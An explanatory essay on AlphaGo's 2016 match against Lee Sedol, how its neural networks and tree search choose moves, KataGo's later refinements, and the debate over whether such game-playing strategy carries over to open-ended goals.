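# AlphaGo's moves and strategy beyond human play: how game-playing systems choose a move, and whether the ability carries over to open-ended goals

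## The match in Seoul and the question it raised

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In Seoul in March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, by four games to one. On each turn, the program takes the board position and outputs one move. Nobody programmed a plan for the game into it, but over a couple of hundred turns its moves added up to long-range play that professional commentators often could not judge until much later. People have argued ever since about what to call this ability and whether it could also appear in work that has no final score, such as running a company.

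### Go and its final count

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The board starts empty and Black goes first. Stones never move once placed, and they leave the board only when captured. A player captures a stone, or a connected group of stones, by filling every empty point next to it. Players may not recreate an earlier position, which prevents endless loops of capture and recapture. They compete mostly for territory, the empty areas that one side has surrounded.

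The game ends when both players pass in a row. Under the Chinese rules, which the Seoul match followed, each player then counts the points their stones occupy plus the empty points those stones surround. White gets 7.5 extra points for moving second, and the half point makes a draw impossible. The higher total wins by any margin, so when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human, by half a point in 2017, the win counted as much as a fifty-point win would have. Players who see no chance of winning usually resign before the count, as the loser did in all five games in Seoul.

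DeepMind trained AlphaGo partly through self-play, in which a system learns from games against itself or its earlier versions. This training rewarded only the win signal, the win or loss that the rules assign at the end of a game. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) set the reward at +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero for every step before the end, so capturing stones or securing a big corner earned nothing by itself.

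One result is that AlphaGo's play can look careless to a human. It will choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Late in the second game in Seoul, commentators thought its move 167 was a plain blunder that gave Lee a chance to recover. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, suggested that such moves might be better read as a declaration of victory.

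### Why no computer can try everything

In principle, a computer could play Go perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves to the end, noting who wins, and working backwards. The number of sequences is roughly *b* to the power *d*, where *b* is the number of legal moves in a position and *d* is the length of the game. For Go, Silver and colleagues put *b* at about 250 and *d* at about 150, which gives around 10^360 sequences. Chess, with about 35 legal moves a turn for about 80 turns, has around 10^123. A machine that had checked a billion billion Go sequences every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36, so faster hardware would not make this search feasible.

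(A different number, 10^170, often appears in accounts of AlphaGo, including Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. It counts board positions. There are far fewer of those than games, because many orders of play lead to the same position.)

Chess programs got around the problem by looking a limited number of moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula written by people. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. The method didn't work for Go because nobody knew how to write the formula. All the stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on fights that may not have started yet. Players speak of a stone's "influence" on the area around it, and DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* says there is no exact way to measure it. Before AlphaGo, the best programs played at the level of strong amateurs.

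AlphaGo's designers used neural networks to deal with both the number of possible moves and the lack of a scoring formula. Neural networks are large mathematical functions fitted to examples. AlphaGo's policy network gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, so the program can ignore most of the 250. Its value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, so the program can stop searching well before the end of the game. Both networks guide AlphaGo's tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position before the program moves.

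### Five games in March 2016

In October 2015 AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. But Fan was a 2-dan professional, while Lee was a 9-dan, the highest rank, and had won 18 international titles. Experts had found errors in AlphaGo's play against Fan, and Lee predicted that he would win in a landslide. Google admitted after the match that AlphaGo's 4–1 win had surprised its own people too.

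The match's most famous move came in game two, on 10 March. AlphaGo, playing Black, made a shoulder hit on move 37, placing a stone diagonally against an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. Shoulder hits are common, but this one was a line farther from the edge than usual. Playing there lets the opponent take more territory along the edge, and players had long thought that gave away too much.

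At first, people watching thought something had gone wrong. Google Arts & Culture quotes a match commentator who double-checked his screens for an error before deciding that the move was original. In the LessWrong forum discussion *what was so great about move 37*, a viewer of the English broadcast remembers the 9-dan professional Michael Redmond placing the stone on his demonstration board, then moving it elsewhere because he was sure it couldn't belong there. Quartz ran the line "It's not a human move." Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to play his next move. He later said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said.

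Google reported that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a human's choice. The estimate came from a policy network that had learned to imitate strong players from some 30 million positions on an internet Go server. Silver and colleagues describe a network of this kind that picked the human's actual move 57% of the time on positions it had not seen before. That makes it a decent model of ordinary play, but it is less reliable for very rare moves, and it learned mostly from strong amateurs rather than players like Lee. We can therefore conclude little more from the figure than that a human was very unlikely to choose the move.

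The 1 in 10,000 figure also measures only how surprising a move is. Lee's move 78 in game four, the one game he won, got the same figure. Anyone can play an improbable move by picking a point at random, as noted in the Google Arts & Culture text, so such a move deserves credit only if it works.

Demis Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's co-founder, calls move 37 decisive in *From games to biology and beyond*, written ten years after the match. He writes that a hundred or so moves later the stone stood in exactly the right place to win the game. The main developer of the Go program KataGo gives the move less credit in the LessWrong discussion. According to the developer, modern programs, which are stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, show almost no change in their evaluation of the game around move 37. The developer adds that Lee's answer was fine and that Black had other moves about as good.

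The later programs are better evidence of whether the move swung the game. A stone that proves useful a hundred moves later may have been part of a plan, or the later play may have made use of a stone that was already there, and we can't tell which in hindsight.

The KataGo developer also reports that a recent KataGo network, which learned from self-play, gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search. That is 2,500 times the 1 in 10,000 that a network trained on human games gave the same move. The move involves no sharp tactics, and its possible results are fairly easy to picture. The hard part is judging whether those results will be good over the next 50 to 100 moves. Professionals in 2016 did not have the feel for that, and the developer doubts that any person or program could judge it by brute calculation.

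The human experts disagreed about who had been ahead during the game. Lee said he never felt ahead. An Younggil thought control had changed hands several times. Hassabis said AlphaGo's own estimate had strongly favoured it from about the middle of the game, when the professional commentators could not tell who was leading.

### Measuring strength

A single match is a small sample, and the literature relies on two other yardsticks. An Elo rating is a number on a scale of playing strength, computed from results, on which only differences mean anything. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *D* points, the expected share of wins is

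1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A lead of 200 points therefore means winning about three games in four, and a lead of 400 about ten in eleven. Silver and colleagues note that a lead of 230 points, which means winning 79% of games, is roughly one amateur rank on the server that supplied their training data.

Elo ratings become uninformative when one side wins nearly every game. AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of its 495 games against other Go programs, so it is hard to tell from that record how large the gap was. Go players have long dealt with this problem by using handicap stones, which are extra stones that the weaker player places before the game starts. Among amateurs, each stone makes up for about one rank. Even with four handicap stones, the programs Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi lost to AlphaGo 77%, 86% and 99% of the time. Humans now receive handicaps against machines too. When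 Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played KataGo in 2026, he received two stones and extra time, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

### Three questions that people run together

"Move 37" has become shorthand for machine brilliance in general, and the shorthand hides three separate questions.

Hardly anyone now disputes that, for Go as a whole, programs play better moves than humans. Ratings, handicaps and match results bear directly on this question. People still disagree about how large the margin is, whether it holds in every kind of position, and whether humans can learn the better moves once a program has shown them.

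The match raised the question of whether AlphaGo's moves come from strategic reasoning. Winning does not settle this, because a printed table of the best move for every one of the 10^170 positions would beat any professional without reasoning about anything. Strategic reasoning here means choosing present actions for their effect on distant outcomes, though some people would ask for more than that. Hassabis sees "incredible foresight" in move 37, and Quartz wrote in 2016 of a nonhuman kind of intuition. On a deflationary reading, AlphaGo calculates very well inside a closed game whose rules never change. KataGo's developer holds a view that fits neither of these neatly, which is that the programs have superhuman intuition, but that it lies on a continuum with the intuition that lets a top professional find moves a strong amateur would never consider. The dispute is partly about words, but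 it is also partly about facts, since researchers can examine a network to check whether it uses information about specific future moves.

The match raised the question of whether AlphaGo's ability carries over to goals without a win signal. A program could reason very well about Go and still be useless at running a business. To train the value network, Silver and colleagues generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and the rules of Go determined the winner of every game. A company cannot replay its first ten years to collect comparable data.

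People at DeepMind have been optimistic from the start that AlphaGo's ability would carry over beyond Go. Silver and colleagues hoped for human-level performance in other domains that had seemed intractable. Google wrote after the match that the methods were general-purpose, but conceded that a machine with the full flexibility of a human mind was still a long way off. A narrower answer is that the ability carries over to goals that a program can test easily and reliably, such as a formal proof. On that view, it weakens or becomes misdirected when goals are open-ended, because there is no agreed final test, or the test comes late, takes a lot of effort or depends on judgement. Hassabis writes that finding a new strategy in Go was impressive, but that true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go itself.

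## How the system chooses a single move

DeepMind published two main designs for AlphaGo's search and the networks that guide it. The first beat Fan Hui in 2015 and, with larger networks and more training, Lee Sedol in 2016. The second, AlphaGo Zero, followed in 2017. It is stronger and much simpler, and it learned without any human games. KataGo and several other programs follow its design.

### Training the 2016 version

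Silver and colleagues first trained the policy network to imitate human players. Training adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the move the human had played. This took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors.

DeepMind also trained a much cruder model that looks only at small patterns of stones. It picks the same move as the human player 24% of the time, compared with 57% for the full network, but it takes 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds. At that speed, a computer can play a game to the end in about a millisecond. Go programmers call these fast games playouts or rollouts.

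An imitation network plays the moves that people tend to play, whether or not they win. So Silver and colleagues made a copy of the network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. They picked the opponent at random from a pool, because a network that only ever meets its latest self can learn tricks that work against nobody else. After each game, the training went back over every move and changed the weights in proportion to

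*z* × ∂ log *p*(*a*|*s*) / ∂*ρ*

where *ρ* stands for the weights, *p*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the network gave to move *a* in position *s*, and *z* is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In words, every move in a won game becomes a bit more likely and every move in a lost game a bit less likely. Researchers call this policy-gradient learning.

This method reinforces a blunder in a won game as much as the move that saved the game, and such errors average out only over a great many games. The training used 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, and took a day. The new network then won more than 80% of its games against the original.

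Silver and colleagues trained the value network last. They first used complete human games, and the network memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so a network can score well by recognising the game. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Taking only one position from each self-play game fixed this, with errors of 0.226 and 0.234. In those games the imitation network played the first part, the program then made one completely random move, and the stronger network played both sides to the end. The value network therefore learned to predict who would win if two copies of a strong player continued from a given position, including some strange positions.

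### Searching in 2016

During a game, the program builds a tree of positions with the current position at the root. In each pass through the tree, called a simulation, the program starts at the root and picks a move for each side in turn until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. It evaluates that position, adds the result to a running average for every move along the path, and starts again from the root.

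The 2016 version evaluated new positions in two ways. The value network gave an estimate *v*, and the crude pattern model played the game out to the end and returned the winner, *z*. The program combined them as

*V* = (1 − *λ*)*v* + *λz*

with *λ* = 0.5, so each counted for half. A playout ends in a real final count, but only after a lot of weak moves by both sides. The value network reflects much better play but is still a guess. In tests, the equal mixture won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two.

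The search took its move probabilities from the imitation network, even though the policy-gradient network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better this way. A search needs several candidates to compare, and they suggest the imitation network worked better because humans choose among a varied set of promising moves, while training to win concentrates on the single best one.

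David Silver, who led the research, said in Wuzhen in 2017 that the version that beat Lee searched about 50 moves deep and examined 100,000 moves a second, according to Okun, who attended for the American Go Association. Deep Blue examined 100 million a second. If Silver's figure for depth is right, the search tree did not reach a benefit a hundred moves away, like the one Hassabis describes for move 37. Such a benefit could affect the choice only through the value network's estimate or the playouts.

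### One network and one rule

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the separate networks with a single one. It takes in a position *s* and outputs a pair,

(*p*, *v*) = *f*(*s*).

Here *p* is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each intersection and one for passing. The number *v* runs from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to +1, a certain win. A value of 0.16 means a 58% chance of winning, because (0.16 + 1)/2 = 0.58. AlphaGo Zero uses no playouts, so it evaluates a new position by *v* alone. In training, it spent about 0.4 seconds on each move, running 1,600 simulations.

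At every step down the tree, the simulation follows the move with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*,*a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*))

The symbols mean:

- *Q*(*s*,*a*): the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached by playing move *a* in position *s*
- *P*(*s*,*a*): the prior, meaning the probability that the network gave to *a* before any search
- *N*(*s*,*a*): the number of simulations that have gone through *a*, which programmers call its visits
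- *N*(*s*): the total visits to all moves from *s*
- *c*: a constant that sets how much the search explores

*Q* is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The other term is a bonus for moves that the network rated as plausible but the search has rarely visited. Each visit to a move increases the denominator, 1 + *N*(*s*,*a*), which shrinks that move's bonus. A visit to a different move increases only the square root in the numerator, so the bonus of the unvisited move grows until the search eventually tries it. After many visits the bonuses are small, and the choice depends mainly on *Q*.

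The 2016 version used nearly the same rule, with *c* = 5. KataGo used *c* = 1.1 in the original design published by its developer, David Wu, but now varies the value. According to KataGo's documentation, the search should explore more when its simulation results vary widely, because another move is then more likely to turn out to be the best.

The rule also chooses the opponent's moves, with the values reversed, so the search concentrates on replies that are good for the opponent. The search needs the exact rules of Go to work out which position follows each move. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, learned a substitute for them.

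When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The probabilities *p* become the priors for the moves from that position, and the program carries *v* back up the path, a step called the backup. For each move on the path, it adds 1 to *N*, adds *v* to a running total *W* (with the sign flipped for the other player), and sets *Q* = *W*/*N*. If a move has had nine visits averaging 0.50 and the tenth returns 0.70, its *Q* rises to 0.52.

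At the end of the search, the program plays move *a* with probability

*π*(*a*) = *N*(*s*,*a*)^(1/*τ*) / Σ *N*(*s*,*b*)^(1/*τ*)

where the sum runs over all the legal moves *b* and *τ* is a "temperature". At *τ* = 1 the program picks moves in proportion to their visits. As *τ* approaches 0, it always picks the most-visited move. AlphaGo Zero used *τ* = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, to get a variety of openings, and practically 0 after that.

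The system chooses the move with the most visits rather than the highest *Q*, the average that estimates how good a move is. A move with three visits can have a high average by luck, but it can collect hundreds of visits only if that average stays high. The 2016 match version searched for longer when the most-visited move and the highest-valued move were different.

### How an odd move wins the search

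Suppose a position has two moves, whose values are chances of winning on a scale from 0 to 1. Move A is conventional. The network gives it a prior of 0.50, and its evaluations average 0.52. Move B looks odd and has a prior of only 0.01, but it is better, with evaluations that average 0.58. Let *c* = 1, and let untried moves start at 0.50, the midpoint of the scale. AlphaGo Zero also starts them at the midpoint of its own scale. The example ignores all other moves and assumes that every visit returns exactly the average, whereas real evaluations vary.

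| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7700 | 0.5100 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 0.6162 | 0.5500 |
| 66 | 66 | 0 | 0.5806 | 0.5812 |
| 67 | 66 | 1 | 0.5811 | 0.6209 |
| about 260 | about 130 | about 130 | 0.581 | 0.581 |
| 1,600 | about 330 | about 1,270 | 0.580 | 0.580 |

The first 66 simulations all go to A. By then B's bonus has grown to 0.01 × √66, or about 0.081, just enough for B to overtake A. The search tries B and gets a value of 0.58 instead of the assumed 0.50, so the next dozen or so simulations also go to B. B draws level with A in visits around the 260th simulation. By the end B has about 1,270 visits and A has 330, so the program plays B when *τ* is near 0. It would play B 79% of the time at *τ* = 1, and 94% of the time at *τ* = 0.5, which squares the visit counts.

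Checking odd moves this way takes little computation. If B had been a bad move with a true value of 0.45, it would have received four of the 1,600 visits.

The prior still matters a lot, though. A search of 60 simulations would never have tried B, and many good moves start with a prior far below 1%. KataGo's documentation shows three positions in which an older network assigned the correct move priors of 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008%. With a prior of 0.008%, the search would not have tried B until about the 74,000th simulation. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the figure that Google gave for a human choosing move 37, it would have taken about 50,000 simulations. That is practical for a program that examines 100,000 moves a second and has minutes available, and AlphaGo's larger *c* would have reduced the number needed.

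Small design choices also change the wait. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a program that normally gives an untried move a starting value somewhat below the average of the position it comes from. In the example, this would roughly double B's wait, to about 130 simulations.

### How training absorbs the search

The search usually chooses better moves than the network does by itself, because it applies the network to positions that are easier to evaluate. From the current board, the network has to evaluate a fight that hasn't been played out. The search plays out some of the fight before using the network, and by then some of the stones may have been captured. It also averages hundreds of evaluations, so some of the errors cancel. When a simulation reaches the end of the game, the search uses the rules to calculate the exact result.

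In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator", because move probabilities *p* go in and better move probabilities *π* come out. The training then teaches the network to produce the better ones directly. For every position in a game of self-play, the program stores the position, the search's *π* and the eventual result *z*. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

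(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + regularisation.

The squared term trains the value. Although *z* is always +1 or −1, the average squared error is smallest when *v* equals the average result. If players win 58% of the games from similar positions, the best *v* is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. A network that learns only from wins and losses therefore learns to output something like a probability.

The middle term trains the network's move probabilities, *p*, to match the search's, *π*. In the example, the search gives B 79% and A 21%, while the network had given B 1% and A 50%. That mismatch makes the term about 3.8 (with natural logarithms), compared with about 0.5 if *p* matched *π* exactly. Regularisation is a small penalty on large weights that discourages memorising.

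After enough such adjustments, B starts with a much higher prior in similar positions. The search then reaches B almost at once and can spend its simulations on what comes after B, where it may find more moves that the network misjudged and can learn from. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as "its own teacher".

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and played 4.9 million games in three days. After three hours, its games were mostly about capturing stones, like a human beginner's. After 19 hours, they showed the basics of territory and influence. The best network so far generated the training games, and a new network replaced it only after winning more than 55% of 400 games against it.

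(Accounts differ on whether the version that beat Ke Jie in 2017 had also learned without human games. Okun reported from Wuzhen that it had trained entirely on the games of earlier versions. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, its training began with human data.)

The loop can also go wrong. If the network misjudges a certain tactic everywhere, the search averages the same error over and over and rates the right move too low. The training data then fill up with searches that rejected the move, and its prior sinks towards zero. KataGo's documentation describes this risk. AlphaGo Zero's remedy was to mix random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that any move might get a visit. But Wu noticed that a good move found this way often got a poor first evaluation and no second chance. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits, equal to

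√(2 × *P* × total visits)

for each move that the search has tried at all. For B this comes to about six visits out of 1,600. Unless the move turns out to be good, KataGo removes the extra visits before training, so that the network doesn't learn to imitate the noise.

More search doesn't always help. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites Haque and colleagues, who compared Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program of the same family, with perfect endgame play. Longer searches and more training both produced more optimal moves overall. But in some positions, the network's first choice was right and a small search replaced it with a wrong move.

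Another weakness is that the win signal carries little information. A long game yields one result, and a network trained only on results isn't shown which part of the board decided the game. Wu also trained KataGo's network to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board, so if it misjudges one corner, the error shows up in that corner. With these and other changes, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of the AlphaZero method, using about a fiftieth of the computation. According to KataGo's training site, self-play moved in August 2026 to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and volunteers have contributed more than 106 million training games.

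### One move at a time

AlphaGo outputs only a move and does not commit to a plan for later moves. The closest thing to a plan is the principal variation, the path through the search tree with the most visits, which shows the predicted course of play. Silver and colleagues published one from an informal game against Fan Hui. Fan did not play the predicted reply to AlphaGo's move, but in his commentary after the game he said he preferred it to his own. AlphaGo did not depend on the prediction, because it searched again from whatever Fan played.

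The program reuses part of its search from one move to the next. Once both players have moved, it keeps the part of the tree below the new position, including the visit counts and average values, and discards the rest. The 2016 match version also kept searching while its opponent was thinking. The saved results are evidence about how good the moves are, and new simulations can overturn them. AlphaGo Zero's network receives the current board, the seven before it and the colour to play, but no record of why earlier moves were chosen. The earlier boards are included mainly because the rules forbid repeating a position.

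In principle, a player in a game like Go loses nothing by working this way. Every position has a true value *v**, the result if both sides play perfectly from there, and

*v**(*s*) = max over *a* of −*v**(*s*′)

where *s*′ is the position after move *a*, and the minus sign is there because one side's gain is the other's loss. A program that knew *v** could forget everything after each turn, pick the best move afresh, and still play perfectly. A stored plan would add nothing.

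Real programs have only estimates of *v**, so their play is only as consistent as those estimates. A stone that helps in the centre raises the estimated value of later positions in which it is useful. On the next turn, the search starts from a board that includes that stone and tends to favour moves that use it. The program applies the same evaluation each time, and the resulting moves can look planned. If the estimates change because the opponent finds a reply that the search had underrated, the program drops the old line at once.

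In one game that DeepMind describes, AlphaGo, playing Black, placed six stones along the second line from the edge, which Go players consider a losing way to play. The stones secured about 4 points of territory and gave White strength and influence, but they kept two groups of White's stones apart. AlphaGo then reduced White's influence from the top and the bottom until it had a winning advantage. DeepMind credits the value network, which evaluates all the stones at once. AlphaGo may have valued the first of the six stones highly because of lines of play in which White gained nothing from its influence. But it could also have found each later step in a new search, and we can't tell from the moves alone which happened.

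### Winning or winning by more

A program trained only on whether it wins or loses still collects points for most of the game, because a bigger lead is safer. Its moves start to look careless once the lead is safe.

Suppose Black is ahead late in the game and has two moves to choose from. A quiet move wins by 1.5 points 98% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. An ambitious move starts a fight that could go wrong. It wins by 11.5 points 93% of the time and otherwise loses by 8.5. The average margin is about 1.5 points for the quiet move and 10.1 for the ambitious one. On AlphaGo's scale, the quiet move is worth 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 and the ambitious one 0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86. AlphaGo plays the quiet move and gives up more than 8 points on average, because its chance of winning is five percentage points higher and the size of the win doesn't affect the value. Over a whole endgame, choices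 like this can turn a comfortable lead into a half-point win like the one against Ke Jie.

This habit also makes AlphaGo's strength harder to measure. In Wuzhen, Silver said that the newest version could give three handicap stones to the version that beat Lee, but he warned that such numbers might not carry over to humans. According to Okun, professionals there suggested that a program given three stones may play so slackly that its opponent gets many chances to catch up.

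Wu changed the objective so that KataGo would be more useful for handicap games and for analysing human play. If *x* is the final margin in points, KataGo's search maximises the average of

sign(*x*) + *k* × (2/π) × arctan((*x* − *x*₀)/*b*)

where sign(*x*) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, *b* is the width of the board, and π is the ordinary constant, about 3.14. The number *x*₀ is the margin that the network predicts at the start of the search. The weight *k* was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 afterwards.

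The arctan curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Near the predicted margin, on a full-sized board with *k* = 0.4, one more point counts about as much as two-thirds of a percentage point in the chance of winning. Far from that margin, extra points add almost nothing, so KataGo gains little by gambling on a huge win. No gain above the predicted margin can count for more than 20 percentage points. Because *x*₀ moves with the game, the next few points still matter even when KataGo is 40 ahead.

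If the network predicts a 6-point win in the position above, the quiet move scores 0.900 and the ambitious one 0.915, so KataGo plays the riskier, ambitious move, while AlphaGo plays the quiet one. If the ambitious move won 92% of the time instead of 93%, KataGo would play the quiet one too.

In the objective that Wu published for KataGo, points can outweigh only a small loss in the chance of winning. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 on the first game of Shin Jinseo's match, therefore goes too far when it calls KataGo a ruthless "perfectionist" that tries to win by as much as possible.

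Point estimates have also proved useful to people. In an interview in Lantz's *go lives*, the speaker says that earlier programs gave players only a win rate, and that KataGo was immediately more useful for teaching because it counted points. A student learns very little from hearing that a move lowered the chance of winning from 99% to 97%, but can do something with the information that it lost four points.

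## Two readings of the same moves: strategy beyond us, or calculation in a closed game

Admirers and sceptics of AlphaGo work from the same papers and game records, and they agree on how the program picks a move. Admirers call this strategy of a kind that people can't match and often can't follow, while sceptics call it fast, accurate calculation in a closed game, where the rules fix everything that can happen.

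### The move that leads to a win

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI, made the case for strategy beyond us in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016). He wrote it after game two of the Seoul match and posted it as AlphaGo was winning game three. Professionals had described games in which Lee seemed to be ahead until control shifted to the program. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee's chances might instead have been falling steadily, through errors too small for anyone to notice, while the board still looked even. If each of 100 moves lowers a player's chance of winning by 0.4 percentage points, that chance falls from 50% to 10% without an obvious mistake.

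AlphaGo's training rewarded only winning, not the early, visible lead in territory that people had expected from a strong opponent. Yudkowsky argued that territory is a human proxy for winning, and that the two are no longer closely linked at AlphaGo's level. He expects the same of powerful optimisation in general, because the best solution to a problem often lacks features that people assumed any solution must have.

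Yudkowsky then asked how a human can explain such a program's moves. Early chess programs had habits, such as moving the queen too often, and someone who knew the habit could predict the program better than someone who only looked for good moves. As the programs improved, these explanations stopped helping, and the only one left was that the move leads to a win. Yudkowsky compared the program to a time machine that checks the future and outputs a move that will win. He knew that real programs are weaker than that, but he claimed that a person without a computer's help should make the same best guess about the program's next move as about the time machine's.

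People may also fail to recognize a strong move even after the program has played it. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the 11th century who can look through any number of designs for cooling a house. This person would throw away a diagram of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know how pressure and heat are related. The professionals in Seoul could see every stone AlphaGo placed, but they didn't know enough to predict how the stones would affect the game. Even after the game, they had seen only one of the many ways it could have continued.

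Yudkowsky didn't think AlphaGo was hiding its strength. It probably had no model of humans, and searched as if its opponent were another AlphaGo.

AlphaGo plays slackly once it is safely ahead, which probably explains some of the puzzling moves he cites as evidence. But slackness does not explain move 37, because KataGo, whose objective, unlike AlphaGo's, includes points, gives that move a high probability.

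### Who can spot a mistake

Yudkowsky's argument relies on a notion he calls efficiency. Arbital, a reference site to which he contributed, sets it out in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. An agent is efficient, relative to an observer and within some domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict in advance. This applies to both its estimates and its choices. Write *I* for everything the observer knows, including the program's output. If the program estimates the chance of winning as *v* and the true chance is *w*, efficient estimates satisfy

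E[*v* − *w* | *I*] = 0,

where E means the average over everything the observer considers possible. If the program plays move *a*, and *b* is any other move the observer can think of, efficient choices satisfy

E[*w*(*a*) − *w*(*b*) | *I*] ≥ 0.

AlphaGo can still be wrong often. Yudkowsky grants that it doesn't play perfectly, and says only that human professionals can't tell where it goes wrong. He compares its moves to share prices, which often turn out to be wrong, although hardly anyone can say beforehand in which direction. So if a professional thinks X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, Yudkowsky advises concluding that X was worse than it looked or that Y was better.

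That is good advice when the program rarely errs and the observer often does. Suppose a program blunders on one move in 1,000. A strong player notices 90% of the blunders, but also objects to 5% of the good moves. When this player objects, the chance that the program really has blundered is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05),

or about 2%. The player has sharp eyes and is still wrong 49 times out of 50.

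AlphaGo lost game four after some strange moves, and Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss at least partly invalidated what he had written. He suggested that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were stupid. The close-looking games might also have been a quirk of Monte Carlo search rather than a sign of play beyond human understanding. He gave the name "Kasparov Window" to the stage at which a machine is partly superhuman but a human can still learn to exploit its flaws, and admitted that this window might be wider than he had thought.

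He still held that the argument applied unchanged to chess, since chess programs had been far beyond humans for years. Arbital's page more cautiously calls a modern chess program efficient relative to an ordinary person but not to every human, because a grandmaster with hours to think might find a real mistake. The companion page, *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, compares chess programs from different years. An amateur could catch a 1985 program moving its queen too often, but could find no such bias in one from 2015.

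A commenter on the first Arbital page doubts that much depends on efficiency, because a system can be smarter than people in some ways, and therefore valuable or dangerous, long before it stops making errors that people can predict. A respondent concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but defends the concept as a short answer to anyone who expects a very capable machine to overlook a plan that a human could think of.

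### A new strategy and a new game

In his 2026 retrospective, Hassabis argues that AlphaGo matters because it went beyond imitating experts and found new strategies. He says the same of AlphaZero, the 2017 successor that taught itself Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero found new strategies in chess even though people had already analysed the game for years with programs stronger than any human. If calculating faster than a human were enough to find such strategies, the older programs should have left fewer to find.

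His essay marks the tenth anniversary of his own company's success, and results from later programs cast doubt on its claim that move 37 decided the game. But he doesn't claim that AlphaGo's search and planning are enough for general intelligence, which he expects will also require models of the physical world and specialised tools.

Inventing a game as deep as Go, which he sets as the bar for true invention, is a different kind of task from finding a strategy. A program can check whether a new Go strategy works by playing a million games, because the rules determine who wins, but no rule determines whether a new game is worth studying. A program could test whether the game ends in a reasonable time, or whether moving first wins too often, but these are only proxies, and a dull game could pass every such test. People would have to play the game for years to learn whether it was worth studying.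 So even an admirer of move 37 distinguishes AlphaGo's task from open-ended goals, which have no win signal.

### A very simple program

The best-known statement of the deflationary reading comes from a DeepMind engineer in the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, transcribed by Coconote. He notices that commentators have begun to call the program "he" and "she" without realising it. To its makers, he says, it is "really a very, very simple program" and nowhere near full AI. He is objecting to treating the program as a person, which the film later calls an obstacle to understanding what AI might do.

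Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, says in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) that she basically agrees, and that "the only problem with Go is scale." Most of AlphaGo's parts are familiar to her students. DeepMind trained the networks by standard methods, and Go programs had used Monte Carlo tree search since the 2000s. The new idea was to use the networks in the search, and making that work took very large scale and careful engineering.

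She is right that the recipe is simple, but a simple recipe can produce something complicated. A short description can cover the code that trains a network, but not the weights that training produces. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes this point about language models, whose builders choose the training procedure but can't work out the resulting behaviour by inspecting billions of numbers. The same holds on a smaller scale for a Go network. Knowing how DeepMind trained the value network does not explain why it rates a position highly after a particular move.

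### Why games are unusual

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, directed his doubts at the games rather than the programs. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," he says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), and he wasn't sure that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily. The article, which also quotes several other researchers, describes a number of ways in which Go is easier than most of life:

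- Both players see the whole position. Business negotiations and medical diagnoses involve hidden information.
- A computer can simulate the game perfectly. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms, said that simulators taught them basic physics but missed the details of touch needed to screw on a bottle cap.
- The goal is a single number. A self-driving car has to deliver its passenger, obey the law and weigh human lives under uncertainty, and someone has to turn all that into an objective.
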